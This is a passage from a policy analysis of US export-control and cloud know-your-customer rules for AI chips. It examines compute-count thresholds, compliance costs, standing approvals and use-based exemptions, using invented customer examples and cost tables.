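A total count can also make some customers look larger than they are. The Semiconductor Industry Association describes a similar problem with the AI Diffusion Rule's national limits on computing power. Partly finished chips that moved between factories in different countries would count toward each country's total, so in the association's example 0.9 million TPP of real capacity was counted as 2.7 million. In the cloud, a provider might rent 1,000 H100s to a reseller, who rents them to a hosting company, which rents 50 each to 20 small businesses. If the provider and the reseller each report their largest customer, the government sees two accounts with 1,000 chips, although no business uses more than 50. To avoid this,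 the count would have to subtract whatever a customer sublets, and resellers would have to report their own large customers.

### The semiconductor industry's objection

The association submitted its comments in April 2025, a month before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had written that the rule would address only the starkest risks at the frontier and leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. The association said this was incorrect because the rule imposed controls on mainstream computing products "regardless of use case or cluster size". Its members, which account for more than 99% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue, have a commercial interest in selling chips without a licence.

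The complaint about use is accurate, because a chip exported for a weather model needed the same permission as one exported for a chatbot. The complaint about cluster size is overstated, because the rule had an exception for small volumes, which the association criticises later in the same document. The exception's limit of 26.9 million TPP per year would have covered the chips for any one of the five invented customers. But the exception did not apply to sales through distributors or to transfers within a country, so some small buyers would still have needed a licence.

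The association also argued that the limit was already outdated. The TPP of some members' products had risen almost fourfold in two years, and those members expected later products to double or triple it again. Based on the TPP figures in a National Law Review article (2026), the exception would have covered about 1,700 H100s but only 747 B200s or 498 B300s.

Under a fixed threshold, a total count will catch more harmless customers every year, because ordinary customers upgrade their chips too. A company with 430 H100s that replaced each one with a chip four times as fast would pass 26.9 million TPP without adding a chip or changing its business. Reaching the threshold with fewer chips is not a flaw in itself, since 498 B300s can do as much computing as 1,700 H100s. The remote access rule makes it more likely that harmless customers will be caught, because its threshold of 12 million TPP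 is less than half the old limit, although the rule covers only computing for restricted companies.

### What the checks cost

The burden on a harmless customer varies greatly depending on whether the check involves verifying its identity, learning about its project or making it wait for a licence. The table gives invented but plausible figures for one of the customers with 1,000 H100s.

| Burden | Assumption | Cost | Share of the $4.3 million rental |
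|---|---|---|---|
| Proving identity and ownership | 10 hours of work at $100 | $1,000 | 0.02% |
| Explaining the project in detail | 200 hours of work at $200 | $40,000 | 0.9% |
| Waiting 60 days for a licence | 1,000 reserved chips idle at $2 per hour | $2.9 million | 67% |

An identity check is cheap for a customer this large, but checking every customer is expensive for providers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include large cloud companies, objected to the Commerce Department's 2024 draft cloud rule partly for this reason. CCIA (2024) argued that a provider would have to collect and verify information about its American customers to find its foreign ones, and that the Department had no authority to demand this. A tier starting at 750 chips would largely avoid the practical problem, since providers would have to check only their largest accounts.

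Small providers have a more persistent problem, because much of the cost of a compliance programme is fixed. If the staff and software cost $500,000 a year, a provider with 500 large customers spends $1,000 on each, while a provider with five spends $100,000. The i2Coalition, a trade group for companies that run internet infrastructure, describes most of its members as small or medium-sized in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). It rejected the Department's cost analysis as flawed and complained that there was no evidence the rule would work.

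The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, raised a similar doubt in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It argued that the government had provided too little evidence of how foreign hackers use American clouds to show that the benefits would justify the cost. Both organisations were commenting on a draft that required identity checks from the first dollar a foreign customer spent, so their objections apply less to a tier for a few hundred large accounts.

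Heim and colleagues expect customer checks to have a limited effect on competition, because the checks would target providers of large-scale AI infrastructure and customers whose workloads cost at least tens of millions of dollars. But each of the five invented customers pays only $4.3 million, so a regulator that lowers the threshold far enough to find large groups of agents can no longer rely on this argument.

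Explaining a project takes more work, and industry groups disagree about how much sellers already know. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which several trade groups signed, told the Department that cloud providers do not readily have information such as their customers' AI training practices. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that manufacturers who equip a data centre have to understand its intended use, networking and energy consumption to supply the right products. Each account supported what the group was asking for. The cloud companies wanted fewer reporting duties, and the chip companies wanted BIS to trust sales through distributors because the manufacturer already knew the buyer.

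A sales team that negotiates a contract for 1,000 networked GPUs probably learns whether the customer wants to train a model or forecast the weather, but it has no reason to learn what data the customer will train on or how large the model will be. Asking about a customer's general purpose should therefore take little more work than checking their identity. A detailed technical account would take engineers' and lawyers' time, and it might reveal trade secrets to a provider that develops competing models.

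Waiting is the most expensive burden. If the customer has already reserved its chips, each idle day costs $48,000, more than the detailed explanation of its project would cost. BIS's remote access rule gives data centres 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep providing restricted companies with more than the threshold amount. A decision that took 90 days would last as long as the entire rental in the example.

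A licence can also depend on facts that have nothing to do with the customer. BIS's January 2026 rule on certain chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, requires, among other things, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States. A Chinese weather institute can't help meet that condition by being open about its work, because it has no influence over American sales.

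A regulator can set a due diligence tier without requiring a licence. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected mainly to a worldwide licensing regime with national quotas. That objection is a strong argument against making harmless customers wait for permission, but a weak one against asking who they are.

### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to spare harmless customers is to raise the tier's threshold. The next table shows what a count of all H100s in use at one time would catch at three thresholds. The last column assumes 44 agents per eight-chip server, as in the earlier example with a 100-billion-parameter model.

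| Threshold | The five customers (1,000 chips each) | Trillion-token chatbot (16,400 chips) | 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations (32,500 chips) | Agents a customer could run just below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | Caught | Caught | Caught | 4,100 |
| 5,000 | Missed | Caught | Caught | 27,500 |
| 20,000 | Missed | Missed | Caught | 110,000 |

A threshold of 20,000 chips would exempt almost everyone who isn't a leading AI company. It would also defeat most of the purpose of counting inference, since someone could run about 110,000 agents without being asked any questions.

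A threshold of 5,000 chips would also miss some capable models. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train the base model for R1, equivalent to about 1,300 chips for 90 days. DeepSeek did not rent those chips from a US cloud provider, and the figure excludes earlier experiments. But a developer who rented the same amount would look much like any of the five customers and would fall far below the threshold.

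A regulator also could not set the threshold once and leave it. A threshold stated in TPP would have to rise to spare ordinary companies as they buy faster chips, but fall to catch the same number of agents as models become more efficient.

### Lighter duties for smaller customers

A regulator could keep a low threshold but ask for less at that level. For example, it might require customers with more than 750 chips to prove their identity and ownership, those with more than 5,000 to also state their purpose, and those with more than 20,000 to describe their projects in detail. On the invented costs above, the five customers would then spend $5,000 in total, compared with $205,000 if they all had to describe their projects as well.

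In return, the provider would know the names of all five but not which was training a model. That may be enough for some purposes. Heim and colleagues argue that records linking computing to real companies help investigators find out who was responsible after an incident. If someone used 1,000 rented chips to run a large fraud, police could start with a verified account owner instead of a stolen payment card. But the records would give the provider little help in noticing the fraud while it was happening.

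The plan also helps larger harmless customers less. The trillion-token chatbot company would have to state its purpose, and if it grew by 25% it would have to describe its project in detail, even though it may never have trained a model. A regulator could let such customers skip the detailed description once they had stated their purpose, but the total count would then become a two-step count at the top tier.

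### Standing approval for known customers

Some customers are so well known that repeating the same checks achieves little. A government could, for example, review a national weather institute once and then let it rent up to 2,000 H100s for three years without further checks. If the institute signed four contracts a year, it would go through one detailed review instead of twelve.

BIS tried something similar for data centres in October 2024. Its "validated end user" programme let approved operators obtain advanced chips more quickly. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that BIS promised a thorough review, which might require detailed information about the operator's customers, security and compliance procedures. The host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe.

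Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule split the programme in two, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could apply for a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere, if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and those countries. Other companies could apply for approval to build data centres up to a specified size in specified locations.

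According to Holland & Knight, the remote access rule then removed the data centre programme, although the rule's separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates exempts transactions that involve only preapproved entities. A standing approval saves time only while the government keeps the programme going, and the data centre programme lasted about two years.

The main drawback is that the government would no longer know what the approved body does next. A university may have thousands of researchers, and one group could train a language model on chips rented for climate research. Limiting the number of chips reduces this risk less than it seems to, because 2,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days but could perform 7.5 × 10²⁵ over the three years of the approval. The approval would also need to limit total hours or require the body to tell the provider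 about any large training run.

Standing approval also favours established organisations. A new drug-discovery company might do work as harmless as the weather institute's but have no record for a reviewer to examine. The Semiconductor Industry Association made a related complaint that the worldwide approvals would concentrate the market in a few large cloud providers.

Regulators could also approve the provider instead of the customer. The draft cloud rule of 2024 would have let BIS exempt providers from its identity checks if they ran programmes to deter abuse of their services. *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes the institute's work on options for such programmes, including one that a consortium of providers would run together. An exemption like this would spare every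 harmless customer of an approved provider from the checks, and sharing the work could reduce small providers' fixed costs.

This approach suits some dangers better than others. A provider can often recognise a hacker's server because it attacks other computers or attracts complaints, but a company that quietly trains a model gives no such sign. Even a light tier supplies information about customers' identities, which the government would not have if the provider had never collected it.

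### Exemptions by declared use

Exempting particular uses would help the retailer, and also the weather institute if the regulator wrote a second exemption. But a customer has to describe its work to claim an exemption, and somebody has to check who the customer is. So an exemption can remove a licence requirement or the heaviest reporting duties, but not the identity check or the first question about purpose. It is worth a great deal to a customer who would otherwise lose $2.9 million waiting for a licence, and very little to one who would otherwise spend $1,000 proving its identity.

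The customer also loses some freedom to change its business. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) interprets the US exclusion for recommenders as not covering systems that incorporate generative models, so a Chinese retailer that relied on the exclusion could lose it by adding a shopping assistant that writes its own answers.

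A regulator would struggle to exempt many harmless customers without also exempting risky ones. An exemption for weather forecasting would be fairly safe under a tier meant to find AI developers, but it might relieve only a handful of cloud customers. If most of the harmless customers above the threshold are companies serving finished models, only an exemption for inference would relieve most of them. That exemption would also cover a customer running thousands of agents for fraud, and a developer could hide training by labeling it inference.
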